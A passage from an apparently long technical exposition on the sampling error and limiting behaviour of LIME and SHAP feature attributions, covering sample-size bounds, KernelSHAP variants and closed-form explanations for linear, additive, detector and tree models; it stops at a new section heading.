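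The model that stores a coin toss for each picture also reaches the ceiling, whatever the number of patches. With 72 patches, about 9,300 equally weighted samples would bring the total error of its scores below 0.1 in 95% of runs. So LIME's default number of samples is roughly nine times too small for this purpose in about the worst case, rather than $10^{47}$ times too small.

A program can estimate $\sigma_r$ from the residuals of the regression, with no extra calls to the network. If the residuals are typically 0.1, each score has a standard error of about 0.006. The fitted residuals slightly understate the true ones, because the surrogate was fitted to the same samples. For tables with four ranges per column, a given feature counts as present in only a quarter of the samples, so the comparison is less balanced. Each score for a coin-toss model would then have a standard error of about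 0.016 at the default 5,000 samples.

Small bandwidths do cause trouble, but much less than the theorem suggests. With a bandwidth of 0.1 and 72 patches, a half-erased picture has a weight of about 0.014. A few pictures with fewer patches erased therefore dominate the fit, and 1,000 samples are equivalent to roughly 400 equally weighted ones. The upper bound on the standard error rises from about 0.03 to 0.05, while the number of samples the theorem requires rises from $10^{50}$ to $10^{196}$. The low weights also give LIME's penalty term more influence, as Garreau and von Luxburg warn for tabular data, and here it would shrink the scores by about 15%. Repeating the run would not reveal the shrinkage, because it affects every run.

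### Why an error of 0.03 can change the ranking

An error of 0.03 hardly matters for a patch with a score of 0.5. But if 60 patches share a probability of 0.9, their average score is 0.015, half the size of the error. An error that large can change which patches rank highest, and LIME shows the user only those.

Suppose two patches have limit scores of 0.06 and 0.03, and the standard error of each is near the ceiling. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.045, so a run puts the patches in the wrong order about one time in four. Getting the order right 97.5% of the time would take around 8,500 samples. (A patch can also have a low score because the network responds only when many patches are present together, which makes it harder to tell from noise.)

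The top of the ranking is less reliable than the order of any single pair, because picking the largest of 60 noisy scores favours those with large positive errors. If all 60 limit scores were zero and the errors were at the ceiling, the highest score in a typical run would still be about 0.07, which is larger than the genuine 0.06 in the last example. If each run highlighted its top five patches, two runs would have less than half a patch in common on average.

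How unstable this makes LIME on a real photograph depends on $\sigma_r$. If the network's probability barely changes when patches are removed, the residuals are small and so are the errors. Small scores alone don't show whether the errors are small, because they mean only that the surrogate explains little of the variation, and the remaining variation can be large or small.

Repeated runs show the same spread on simpler models. Garreau and von Luxburg ran tabular LIME 100 times on a single prediction of a random forest trained on Boston house prices. They display the spread of every coefficient instead of a top-five list because the ranking varies from run to run. Garreau and Mardaoui repeated LIME five times on handwritten digits, using pixel detectors and linear functions. The scores in these experiments scatter around the predicted limits, but the experiments don't estimate the residuals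 of a deep network. The ceiling of 0.03 is therefore safe for a deep network but may be pessimistic.

### Permutation sampling for Shapley values

Permutation sampling has a guarantee that a reader can check in a few lines. Each random ordering of the features gives one change in output for each feature. If the output lies between 0 and 1, every change lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality then says that the average over $m$ orderings misses a given Shapley value by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2}$. For 60 features, the probability that any of the scores misses by that much is at most 60 times as large. Setting $\varepsilon=0.1$ and the total failure probability to 0.05 gives

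$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{0.1^2}\log\frac{2\times60}{0.05}\approx1{,}560$$

Each ordering takes about 60 model calls, so the total is roughly 93,000 for any model with outputs in that range.

This total stays the same when absent features take their values from a random row of reference data, provided the program draws one new row for each ordering. Averaging over 100 reference rows for every set of features would multiply the calls by 100. With one row per ordering, the changes still lie between −1 and 1, and their average still converges to the right value.

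The comparison with LIME's $10^{50}$ is a little unfair, because the 0.1 here applies to each score separately and LIME's theorem bounds the total error. To guarantee a total error of 0.1 by the same route, each of the 60 scores would have to be accurate to $0.1/\sqrt{60}$, or about 0.013. That takes 60 times as many orderings and 5.6 million calls. Li and colleagues avoid most of this cost by sampling sets of features directly and bounding the error vector as a whole. They need at most

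$$\frac{4\,d\,D\,C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac2\eta$$

calls, where $D$ depends only on how the method weighs sets of different sizes. For Shapley values with 60 features, $D$ works out at about 7.6, and with $C=\frac12$ the total is about 170,000 calls.

### What the KernelSHAP guarantees depend on

KernelSHAP is harder to analyse than permutation sampling because, like LIME, it estimates a matrix and a vector from the same samples. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) proves that its scores converge to the Shapley values when the model's outputs are bounded. The paper also proposes an "unbiased" version, which computes the matrix exactly and estimates only the vector, and proves that its variance falls in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. This variance depends on the model through the covariance of $Zv(Z)$, the mask multiplied by the model's output on it.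 Covert and Lee could not prove the $1/n$ rate for the original KernelSHAP, though they observed it in their experiments.

Unbiased KernelSHAP has the better theory but needs far more samples than the original. Covert and Lee explained 100 predictions in each of four datasets and counted the samples needed to reach a fixed accuracy. The unbiased version needed between 24 and 1,270 times as many as the original. The sum model suggests a reason. Because the model is additive, the original's regression has no residual and recovers the exact scores, while the unbiased version still has to average out the variation in $Zv(Z)$.

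A finite-sample guarantee that reflects this advantage came with a modified algorithm. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, change how the program picks its masks. KernelSHAP's sampling favours masks that keep very few or nearly all features. Their method, Leverage SHAP, first draws the number of features to keep, with every size equally likely, and then a random set of that size. With $d$ features and failure probability $\delta$, it needs on the order of

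$$d\log\frac d\delta+\frac{d}{\epsilon\delta}$$

model calls, after which the estimated scores $\tilde\phi$ satisfy

$$\lVert\tilde\phi-\phi\rVert^2\le\epsilon\,\gamma\,\lVert\phi\rVert^2$$

The quantity $\gamma$ measures how badly the best additive fit misses the model, relative to the part that the fit captures. It plays the same role as $\sigma_r$ in LIME. For an additive model, $\gamma$ and the error are both zero. The order-of-magnitude notation omits a constant, and nobody knows $\gamma$ before running the method, so the theorem doesn't give a number of calls as directly as Hoeffding's inequality does. But Musco and Witter found that accuracy got worse as $\gamma$ grew for every regression-based method they tried. They add that later work by Chen and colleagues (2025) gives finite-sample guarantees for KernelSHAP itself.

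The accuracy figures for Leverage SHAP are encouraging. On the hardest of eight datasets, with ten model calls per feature, its median squared error was 0.9% of the squared length of the score vector, which means an error of about a tenth of the vector's length. The SHAP library's optimised KernelSHAP had 1.6%, and a plain version 8.8%. However, all the models were boosted decision trees, which allow a fast exact calculation of the Shapley values to compare against. A deep network with 60 features doesn't allow this. Covert and Lee also used boosted trees, along with a logistic regression.

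In Li and colleagues' worst-case guarantee, the number of calls depends on the model only through $C$, its largest output. The average squared error depends on the mean of the squared outputs over the sampled masks, which may be far smaller than $C^2$. Their algorithm, Adalina, reduces this error further. As it samples, it learns a function whose Shapley values are all zero and subtracts that function from the outputs. This makes the values being averaged smaller without changing the scores being estimated.

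Pairing the masks takes less computation. Whenever the program draws a mask, it also runs the model on the complement, which keeps exactly the features that the first mask removed. Covert and Lee found that pairing made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average, and Mayer and Wüthrich prove that it helps. According to Li and colleagues, pairing is equivalent to estimating the scores of a function equal to half the difference between the model's output on a mask and its output on the complement. If each feature is coded as +1 when present and −1 when absent, switching to the complement flips every sign, so a product of two features stays the same and cancels out of the difference. Interactions between two features therefore add nothing to the sampling error, though interactions among three still do.

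Users who don't want to rely on any of these bounds can use the samples themselves to decide when to stop. Covert and Lee suggest estimating the standard errors as the samples come in and stopping when the largest is below some fraction, say 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. They suspect that similar ideas would work for LIME. The rule can require many samples when this gap is small. If LIME's scores span 0.1 and the errors are at the $1/\sqrt n$ ceiling, it takes a million samples to meet the 1% threshold.

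### Depth and the cost of sampling

LIME and SHAP converge more slowly when there is a larger part of the output that no additive function of the masked features can fit, but depth in itself doesn't slow them. When the output is a probability, the size of that part has a maximum, which the match model reaches with two ReLU units. A network with a hundred layers can't exceed this maximum, and may stay well below it on a photograph where the patches contribute almost independently.

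Deep networks are probably less additive than the models people explain by hand, so LIME's standard error at its default settings, which is zero for a linear function, can be as high as 0.03 for a network. Taking four times as many samples halves that error. SmoothGrad can need many more noisy copies of the input when the network is steep.

Depth does make each sample slower to compute. On a network that processes 100 images a second, LIME's 1,000 copies take ten seconds, and the 93,000 calls needed to guarantee that 60 Shapley values are accurate to within 0.1 take about a quarter of an hour. On a network ten times slower, the same guarantee would take more than two and a half hours.

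## What the explanation converges to on simple models

A guarantee that the scores converge is of little use unless the user knows what the limiting scores mean. For a few simple models, the limit explanation has a closed form, so we can compare each score with what the model does.

All of these formulas come from one fact. In the limit, a tabular LIME score is a difference between two averages:

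$$\beta^f_j=\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ inside the input's range}\bigr]-\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[f(x)\mid x_j\text{ outside it}\bigr]$$

Here $\mathbb E_\pi$ is the weighted average over LIME's samples. The formula is a rearrangement of one that Garreau and von Luxburg prove for every bounded model. The two-pixel formula has the same form, though for images it generally requires a very large bandwidth.

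### Linear models

An image model is linear if its output is a weighted sum of pixel values, $f(x)=\sum_u\lambda_ux_u$. When LIME masks a patch, each pixel $u$ in it changes from its original value $\xi_u$ to a replacement value $\bar\xi_u$. If $J_j$ is the set of pixels in patch $j$, the output on a masked copy is

$$f(x)=f(\bar\xi)+\sum_{j=1}^d z_j\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u)$$

If a model is linear in the pixels, its output on the perturbed images is a linear function of the zeros and ones that mark which patches are kept. At any bandwidth, the surrogate therefore fits it perfectly, and the score of patch $j$ is the sum, over the pixels in the patch, of the model's weight times the difference between the original and replacement values. Garreau and Mardaoui checked this formula on a handwritten digit, using a model whose weights grew towards the lower right corner. One patch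 in that corner had a score of zero despite the large weights, because its pixels were all black and the replacement colour was also black.

LIME's scores depend as much on the replacement colour as on the model's weights. Suppose a model adds up the brightness of all pixels with equal weight. If LIME masks patches with black, each patch's score is its total brightness. If LIME uses its default, the patch's own average colour, masking leaves the total unchanged and every score is zero. Both sets of scores correctly measure the effect of masking, but the zeros do not mean that the model ignores the patches.

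For text, even a linear model gives only an approximate formula. Mardaoui and Garreau study models that are linear in a document's TF-IDF vector, which is always normalised to length 1. Deleting one word therefore increases the entries of the remaining words, and the exact result no longer holds. For documents in which no single word dominates, they find that a word's score is about 1.36 times the product of its weight and its TF-IDF value. If all words count equally, the factor is 1.6 for a very large bandwidth and about 1.3 at the default, so it now depends on the bandwidth.

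For a linear model on a table, the difference of averages becomes

$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\,(m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}})$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ is the average sampled value of column $j$ inside the input's range and $m_{\text{out}}$ is the average over the other ranges. The score is proportional to $\lambda_j$, which is also the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_j$. The bandwidth drops out because the weights treat all values outside the range alike.

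However, the factor in brackets can be zero. Suppose a column's training values run evenly from −10 to 10, and the input's value is 1. With the default four ranges, the averages within them are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The input lies in the range from 0 to 5, so the column's score is $\lambda_j$ times $2.5-(-7.5-2.5+7.5)/3$, or about $3.3\lambda_j$. With five ranges, the averages are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and the input lies in the middle range. That range's average is 0, and so is the mean of the other four, so the score is zero however large $\lambda_j$ is. Garreau and von Luxburg ran this experiment with a linear model of ten features and a centrally placed input. All ten scores fell to near zero when they changed from four ranges to five.

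The earlier *Explaining the Explainer* found that the bandwidth can also reduce a feature's score to zero. It analysed a variant of LIME that weights each sample by its actual distance from the input. The score is again $\lambda_j(m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}})$, but both averages now depend on the bandwidth. For $f(x)=10x_1-10x_2$ and a bandwidth of 1, the limit scores are about 11.4 and −4.1. The model depends equally strongly on both features, so the scores differ in size only because of where the input lies relative to the samples and the range boundaries. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against reading much into the sizes of the coefficients. When they reduced the bandwidth to 0.53, the score of $x_2$ fell to zero while that of $x_1$ did not.

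Samples near the input count for more, so a feature's weighted samples centre on a point between the middle of the sampling distribution and the input's value. Shrinking the bandwidth moves this point towards the input's value. If the point reaches the midpoint of the input's range on the way, the weighted values outside the range balance around it, $m_{\text{in}}$ equals $m_{\text{out}}$, and the score is zero. For example, with standard Gaussian samples and an input value of 0.5, the range runs from 0 to 0.67 and the score is zero at a bandwidth of about 0.70.

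Default LIME cannot lose a feature of a linear model in this way. On non-linear models the bandwidth matters again and can even determine the sign of a score. Garreau and von Luxburg show a score that changes sign with the bandwidth for a kernel regressor trained on wine data. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" has a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2.

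### Additive models and unused features

An additive model has the form $f(x)=\sum_jf_j(x_j)$, where each component $f_j$ depends on one feature but may be nonlinear. The score that tabular LIME gives to feature $j$ is the average of $f_j$ inside the input's range minus its average outside. This score does not depend on the other components or, as before, on the bandwidth.

SHAP gives a sharper answer here. In interventional SHAP, which draws absent features from a reference distribution regardless of the features still present, switching on feature $j$ replaces the average of $f_j$ by its value at the input. That change is the same in every ordering, so the Shapley value is the centred component:

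$$\phi_j=f_j(\xi_j)-\mathbb E[f_j(X_j)]$$

For a linear model, SHAP gives feature $j$ the value $\lambda_j(\xi_j-\mathbb E[X_j])$. A curved component shows how SHAP differs from LIME. Let $f_j(x)=x^2$, where column $j$ is spread evenly from −10 to 10. The average of $x^2$ is 33.3, so SHAP gives −32.3 to an input value of 1 and −9.3 to a value of 4.9. LIME gives −33.3 to both, because they lie in the same range.

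Both methods give zero to a feature that the model doesn't use. This is one of the defining conditions of Shapley values. Garreau and von Luxburg prove it for tabular LIME with any bounded model, including a network of any depth. LIME samples each column independently, and a sample's weight is a product with one factor per column. If the model ignores column $j$, the weighted average output is therefore the same whether that column's value is inside or outside the input's range, and the two averages cancel.

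Without further assumptions, this result implies that if a column's limit score is not zero, a deep network uses that column somewhere in the sampling box. In practice, a score several standard errors from zero is good evidence of this. A zero score doesn't mean that the column is unused, as the match model's two zero scores showed. The theorem also requires that the network not use the column at all, so it doesn't apply to a network that has learned to rely on the column very little.

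For images, the weights depend on the total number of surviving patches and don't split into separate factors, so an unused patch can have a small nonzero limit score. This score disappears as the bandwidth grows and is negligible in ordinary cases. For a model that depends on two patches out of 60, it is well below 0.001 at the default bandwidth.

### Detectors

Interactions change the picture. Suppose the model returns 1 when $m$ particular patches are all present, and 0 as soon as LIME masks any of them. With a very large bandwidth, the calculation takes two lines. If LIME keeps one of the $m$ patches, the other $m-1$ all survive with probability $2^{-(m-1)}$, and that is the average output. If LIME masks the patch, the output is always 0. So each of the $m$ patches has the limit score

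$$\beta_j=2^{1-m}$$

and the remaining patches have scores of zero. Garreau and Mardaoui's runs on handwritten digits agree with this, for a detector that fires when every pixel of a chosen shape is brighter than 0.5.

For $m=1$ the score is 1, which equals the drop in output when the patch is masked. For $m=10$, masking any one of the ten patches still removes the whole output, but each patch has a score of only 1/512, or about 0.002 (somewhat more at the default bandwidth). The scores also depend on how the image is divided into patches. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a shape lying in one patch loses half its score when even a tiny part of it falls into a neighbouring patch. The default replacement colour can also make all scores zero if the shape lies in patches whose average colour is brighter than the threshold, because painting them over never switches the detector off.

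Scores this small are hard to tell from noise. With equal weights, the standard error of a score is $2\sigma_r/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_r$ is the typical size of the residual. The detector fires on a fraction $2^{-m}$ of the copies, and the surrogate captures almost none of that, so $\sigma_r\approx2^{-m/2}$. The score equals its own standard error when

$$2^{1-m}=\frac{2\cdot2^{-m/2}}{\sqrt n},\qquad\text{that is, when } n=2^m$$

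For $m=10$ this is 1,024 samples, almost exactly LIME's default for images. With that many samples, the detector fires on one copy per run on average. In about 38% of runs it never fires, which makes every score exactly zero. If it fires once for a picture with 60 patches, that copy contains the ten relevant patches and, by chance, about 25 of the others. All of these patches get roughly equal scores, and LIME highlights five of them. To separate the ten relevant patches from the rest, LIME needs perhaps ten copies on which the detector fires, because an irrelevant patch has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of appearing in all ten. That takes around 10,000 samples for $m=10$ and ten million for $m=20$.

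How fast the scores shrink as $m$ grows depends on how the method draws its masks. LIME for text picks the number of deleted words uniformly, so many of its copies are almost complete. For a long document and a large bandwidth, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula gives each word of an $m$-word detector, which requires all $m$ words, a score of about $6/((m+1)(m+2))$. The Shapley value is $1/m$, since each of the $m$ features is equally likely to be the last one added, which switches the detector on. In tabular LIME with four ranges per feature, a feature stays in its range a quarter of the time, so the score is $4^{1-m}$.

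| Features the detector needs | Effect of masking any one | LIME, images | LIME, text | LIME, tables | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.004 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.000004 | 0.1 |

All four methods match the effect of masking on a single-feature detector, but none does when the detector requires two features.

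### Decision trees

A decision tree on tabular data divides the input space into boxes and returns a constant in each, so it is a weighted sum of indicator functions, one per box. Garreau and von Luxburg use this to compute what LIME's explanation converges to for any such tree. Over 100 runs on each of two depth-three trees, LIME's scores agreed with their predictions.

The formula also reveals what the paper calls artefacts. One example is a tree on two features, each divided into four ranges, that returns 1 in one of the 16 cells and 0 elsewhere. For an input inside that cell, both features have a score of 0.32 at the default bandwidth. For an input whose $x_1$ is in the same range but whose $x_2$ is far away, the tree returns 0 at the input and throughout its neighbourhood, and changing $x_1$ alone would never alter the output. Yet the score of $x_1$ is 0.23, and that of $x_2$ is −0.11.

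The score of $x_1$ is correct as an average over LIME's samples. In some samples $x_2$ falls in the right range, and there the model's output depends on $x_1$. LIME's weights barely suppress these samples, because the weights depend on how many columns have left their range, not on how far the values have moved. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect with a tree trained on a two-dimensional bump, where the score of $x_1$ stayed high for two inputs far from the bump but level with it. They consider this undesirable, but they expect it to fade with many features, because an input then rarely lines up with a distant bump. They also suspect that local variation matters more in complicated models.

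A tree over words goes wrong in another way. Mardaoui and Garreau explain a model that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". As a sum of detectors, with $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ marking the three words, it is

$$z_1+z_2z_3-z_1z_2z_3$$

For a long review and a large bandwidth, the values for text detectors with one, two and three words are 1, 0.5 and 0.3. If a model outputs 1 when a review contains either "food" or both of two other words, "food" scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the other two words score 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 each. The ranking looks sensible, and the three words stood out in 100 runs on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words. But if the review contains all three, deleting "food" leaves the output at 1 because the other two words are still there.

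### Sums and compositions

The tree calculations rely on linearity. The limit explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their limit explanations, and multiplying a model by a constant multiplies its scores by the same constant. Shapley values are also linear. Because of linearity, explaining the parts of an additive model, a random forest or an average of several networks is enough to explain the whole.

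Linearity also applies to the last layer of a deep network, but it is of limited help there. A logit is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden units, so the logit's scores are the same weighted sum of the units' scores. However, each of those units is itself a deep function of the input. The relation also fails for probabilities, which LIME usually explains, because the softmax is applied after the sum.

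Depth is a problem because the scores of a composition don't follow from the scores of its parts. For example, two hidden units can use the same two pixels, A and B, again with a very large bandwidth. The first unit returns A plus a half. The second returns A plus the output of the match model, which is 1 when A and B agree and 0 when LIME masks just one of them. Each unit then feeds a ReLU that first subtracts 1.

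| Hidden unit | Both kept | Only A kept | Only B kept | Neither kept | LIME's surrogate | Scores of A and B after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A + ½ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | ½ + A | 0.5 and 0 |
| A + match | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ + A | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The two units have identical surrogates, including the intercept, but after one ReLU, pixel B has a score of 0 for one unit and 0.5 for the other. So no rule can compute the scores after a layer from the scores before it. Such a rule would need information from the residual, which LIME discards.

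In a sense there is a closed formula for every network all the same. Any function of $d$ zeros and ones is a sum of detectors, one for each set $S$ of patches, with suitable coefficients $a_S$. With a very large bandwidth, linearity then gives

$$f(z)=\sum_{S}a_S\prod_{j\in S}z_j,\qquad \beta_j=\sum_{S\ni j}\frac{a_S}{2^{|S|-1}}$$

A linear model has coefficients only for single patches, and a detector has only one coefficient. The match model is $1-z_A-z_B+2z_Az_B$, so A's score is $-1+\frac22=0$. A deep network may have as many nonzero coefficients as there are masks, which is far too many to compute. A model is simple here if we know in advance that nearly all its coefficients are zero.

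*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) takes a similar approach to deep ReLU networks. It assigns attributions to functions that are 1 on a box and 0 elsewhere, then extends them by linearity to piecewise linear functions, which include all ReLU networks. It handles composition by first writing the whole network as one long sum. Applying such a formula to a trained network still requires finding the linear pieces, and there can be an extremely large number of them.

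*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) analyzes attention mathematically. Suppose a simplified model gives each of $d$ words a value $v_j$, pays equal attention to every word present, and returns the average of their values. Deleting a word lowers the average by $(v_j-\bar v)/(d-1)$, where $\bar v$ is the average over the full document. For a long document, the word's LIME score is about $3(v_j-\bar v)/d$ at a very large bandwidth and about $1.8(v_j-\bar v)/d$ at the default bandwidth. So LIME ranks the words correctly and gets the signs right, but it exaggerates the effect of deleting each word by a factor that depends on the bandwidth. Even these results may not hold for a transformer, because real attention weights vary with the words present and a transformer stacks many such layers.

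### The argument from simple cases

Garreau and von Luxburg's view that a method which fails on linear models can't be trusted on deep networks also appears in other papers. Mardaoui and Garreau call it "a risky bet" to use a method on huge language models without guarantees on simple ones. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) apply the same standard to three methods of a different kind. DeConvNet, Guided BackProp and layer-wise relevance propagation trace a network's output back through its layers to the input. Kindermans and colleagues show that none is guaranteed to give what they regard as the correct explanation of a linear model.

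Whether an explanation is correct depends on what it is meant to describe. In an example from Kindermans and colleagues, a quantity $y$ enters only $x_1$, while a disturbance $\epsilon$ enters both features, so $x_1=y+\epsilon$ and $x_2=\epsilon$. The best linear model recovers $y$ as $x_1-x_2$. If $y=0.5$ and $\epsilon=2$, the input is $(2.5,\,2)$ and the output is 0.5. With zero as the replacement value, LIME's formula for linear image models gives scores of 2.5 and −2. Kindermans and colleagues want 0.5 and 0, because $x_2$ contains no information about $y$ and serves only to cancel the disturbance. Both pairs add up to the output. LIME's scores describe the model correctly, since masking $x_2$ raises the output by 2, but they don't show where in the data the signal lies, as the other pair does. The same explanation can therefore pass Garreau and von Luxburg's test and fail that of Kindermans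 and colleagues.

Failure on simple models is a sound reason to reject a method, within limits. A ReLU network can compute a linear function exactly, so a method that fails on linear functions cannot be guaranteed to work on all networks, though it could still work on the networks people train. When LIME drops a feature of a linear model because the feature's values are divided into five ranges, it does so because certain averages balance exactly, and a network's curvature might well upset that balance. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg guess that flaws that appear for linear models should only get worse for complicated ones. Yet in their later paper they expect the alignment artefact to become less visible in high dimensions. Kindermans and colleagues tested their own extrapolation on the neurons of VGG16, a deep image classifier. They found that a direction learned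 from the data captured more of the information in a neuron's input than the neuron's weights did. This supports their claim that the flaw they found in linear models persists in deep ones, but they tested neither LIME nor SHAP.

Passing the test on linear models proves much less than failing it. LIME passes, yet its scores don't distinguish the minimum model from the sum model. A method that returned the coefficients of any linear model and random numbers for any other model would also pass, but it would be useless on the nonlinear networks that people want explained.

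## When a deep network acts like a linear model near an input

The main argument for trusting LIME on deep networks is that LIME returns the right scores for a linear image model and that a smooth function is approximately linear close to any given point. The formulas for linear models should therefore approximately hold for a deep network near the input. Whether they do depends on how sharply the network curves and how far from the input LIME takes its samples.

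### The local linearity argument

Suppose that a model $f$ has second derivatives, and that near the input $\xi$ its Hessian, the matrix of those second derivatives, stretches no vector by more than a factor $K$. Taylor's theorem then gives

$$f(x)=f(\xi)+\nabla f(\xi)^\top(x-\xi)+R(x),\qquad |R(x)|\le\frac K2\lVert x-\xi\rVert^2$$

The first two terms form a linear function. Without its penalty, LIME gives scores that are linear in the model, so the scores for $f$ are the scores for this linear function plus those for the remainder $R$. If $R$ is small wherever LIME samples, the scores for $f$ are close to those for the linear function.

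In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg remark that their linearity assumption is effectively local, because LIME's weights discount distant samples. They write that a bound on the Hessian near the input could replace it if the bandwidth is not too large, though the analysis would be more technical. They did not prove this, and they list the extension to general functions by Taylor expansion as future work. They tried the idea on a kernel ridge regressor, a smooth nonlinear model, trained on Boston house prices. When they estimated its partial derivatives at one input and put them into the formula for linear models, the result roughly agreed with LIME's coefficients.

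How small $R$ has to be depends on the number of features. With that paper's Gaussian samples (centre $\mu$, spread $\sigma$) and distance-based weights, the weighted mean squared distance from the input is

$$\frac{\nu^4}{(\nu^2+\sigma^2)^2}\lVert\xi-\mu\rVert^2+\frac{\nu^2\sigma^2d}{\nu^2+\sigma^2}$$

With $\nu=\sigma=1$ and an input at the centre of the samples, this is $d/2$. The linear term has a typical size of $0.71\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ for any number of features, but the bound on the remainder averages $Kd/4$. With 13 features, the linear term is sure to be the larger one only if $K$ is below about a fifth of the gradient's length. With 1,000 features, $K$ has to be below about a 350th of it. (This is the worst case, in which the model curves equally in every direction. If it curves in only one direction, the remainder averages $K/4$ at most.)

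A smaller bandwidth need not make tabular LIME's scores reflect the model's slopes, even though it shrinks the remainder faster than the linear term, because tabular LIME records only whether a value lies in the input's range. As the bandwidth goes to zero, the weighted samples outside that range concentrate just beyond the edge nearest the input. For a continuous model, the limit score of column $j$ therefore tends to $f(\xi)$ minus the output with $x_j$ moved to that edge. In the earlier example of an input value of 0.5 in a range from 0 to 0.67, the nearest edge is the upper one, so the linear function $\lambda_jx_j$ gets a score of about $-0.17\lambda_j$, opposite in sign to its slope.

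### LIME's images are far from the photograph

On images, LIME mostly doesn't sample near the input. By Euclidean distance between pixel values, a copy with half its patches painted over is typically 71% as far from the original photograph as a copy with every patch painted over. *GLIME* (2023) compared these distances for LIME and for its own, more local sampling, and found that LIME tends to miss points close to the input.

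The gradient at the input can poorly predict how the output changes over such distances. Garreau and Mardaoui followed InceptionV3's prediction along the straight line from a photograph to its painted-over version, and concluded that the slope at either end may give a bad linear approximation. For example, suppose a network with two classes gives "lion" a logit 8 higher than the alternative, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9997, and painting over the lion's face lowers that difference by 10. The slope of the probability at a difference of 8 is 0.0003, so the gradient predicts a drop of about 0.003, whereas the actual drop is 0.88.

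Let $F(p_1,\dots,p_d)$ be the average output when LIME keeps each patch $j$ with probability $p_j$. $F$ is a polynomial, so it is smooth even if the network is not. Its slope with respect to $p_j$ is the average output with patch $j$ kept minus the average output with it masked. For a very large bandwidth, LIME's limit score is this slope when every $p_j$ is one half, rather than a local slope of the network. At the photograph, every $p_j$ is 1, and the slope of $F$ is the drop in output when LIME masks patch $j$ alone. The table gives the slope for one relevant patch in four models.

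| Model | Each patch kept with probability 0.5 | With probability 0.95 | With probability 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of two pixels | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Match between two pixels | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Detector that needs ten patches | 0.002 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Detector that needs either of two patches | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |

Sampling closer to the photograph corrects the first three scores. It also makes the ten-patch detector much easier to explain. With 1,000 copies and a 0.95 probability of keeping each patch, each relevant patch scores 0.63 with a standard error of about 0.06, whereas sampling by coin toss gives a score no larger than its standard error. But as the last row shows, when either of two patches is enough for the detector, a very local explanation gives both a score near zero, because masking only one of them changes nothing.

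Lowering LIME's bandwidth moves its limit explanation towards the right-hand column, but LIME cannot reach that column by removing each patch with probability $1/2$. With 60 patches, a copy has at most one patch missing with probability $5\times10^{-17}$. *GLIME* attributes LIME's instability at small bandwidths to this mismatch between sampling and weighting, because nearly all samples get negligible weights and the penalty term dominates the fit. *GLIME* instead draws copies in proportion to their weights, so that a small bandwidth produces mostly intact pictures. It proves that this version has the same limit as LIME and reaches it exponentially faster.

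### Dimming patches instead of erasing them

Even the masked copy closest to the input is missing a whole patch, which sets a lower limit on distance. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) removed this limit in *S-LIME*. They had noticed the problem when they ran tabular LIME, without dividing feature values into ranges, on a random forest trained on wine data. At a bandwidth of 0.1, LIME returned zero for every feature because almost all the weight lay on the input itself. Changing the bandwidth from 0.75 to 100 changed the feature ranking.

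Their method, s-LIME, multiplies the brightness of each patch by a random number between $1-\sigma$ and 1, gives all copies equal weight, and fits a linear function. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, the score of patch $j$ tends to

$$\sum_{u\in J_j}\xi_u\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_u}(\xi)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in the patch. This is LIME's formula for a linear model with black as the replacement colour, with the network's own gradient in place of the fixed weights. So the local linearity argument does hold for s-LIME, for any network that has a gradient at the input.

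Gaudel and colleagues also measured how linear trained networks are on the samples. They report $R^2$, the share of the variation in the output that the surrogate accounts for, at the bandwidth that gave each method its best average. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, s-LIME reached 0.84 and LIME 0.55 for the image classifier AlexNet, and 0.69 and 0.50 for VGG16. On handwritten digits, s-LIME had no advantage for VGG16, with 0.56 against LIME's 0.57. For a ResNet that classifies time series, s-LIME reached 0.73 and LIME 0.10 on one dataset, and 0.87 and 0.44 on another.

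These figures support the idea that deep networks behave more linearly near an input than across LIME's masked copies. But the surrogates could use only six features on time series and ten on images, so some of the unexplained variation may come from features they left out rather than from nonlinearity. Users also can't learn much from a high $R^2$ on slightly dimmed pictures about what happens when a patch disappears.

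Another difficulty is that the right sampling distance, $\sigma$, depends on the input. For three inputs to the same ResNet, the best $\sigma$ was 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, whereas one value suited all the examples on a logistic regression. A user can search for the $\sigma$ with the highest $R^2$ on each input. Gaudel and colleagues found that this also tended to pick out the features a model uses, on models simple enough for them to check. On decision trees, s-LIME returns zeros once $\sigma$ is small, because a tree's output is flat almost everywhere. The method also doesn't apply to text, because a program cannot delete a fraction of a word.

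### Kinks

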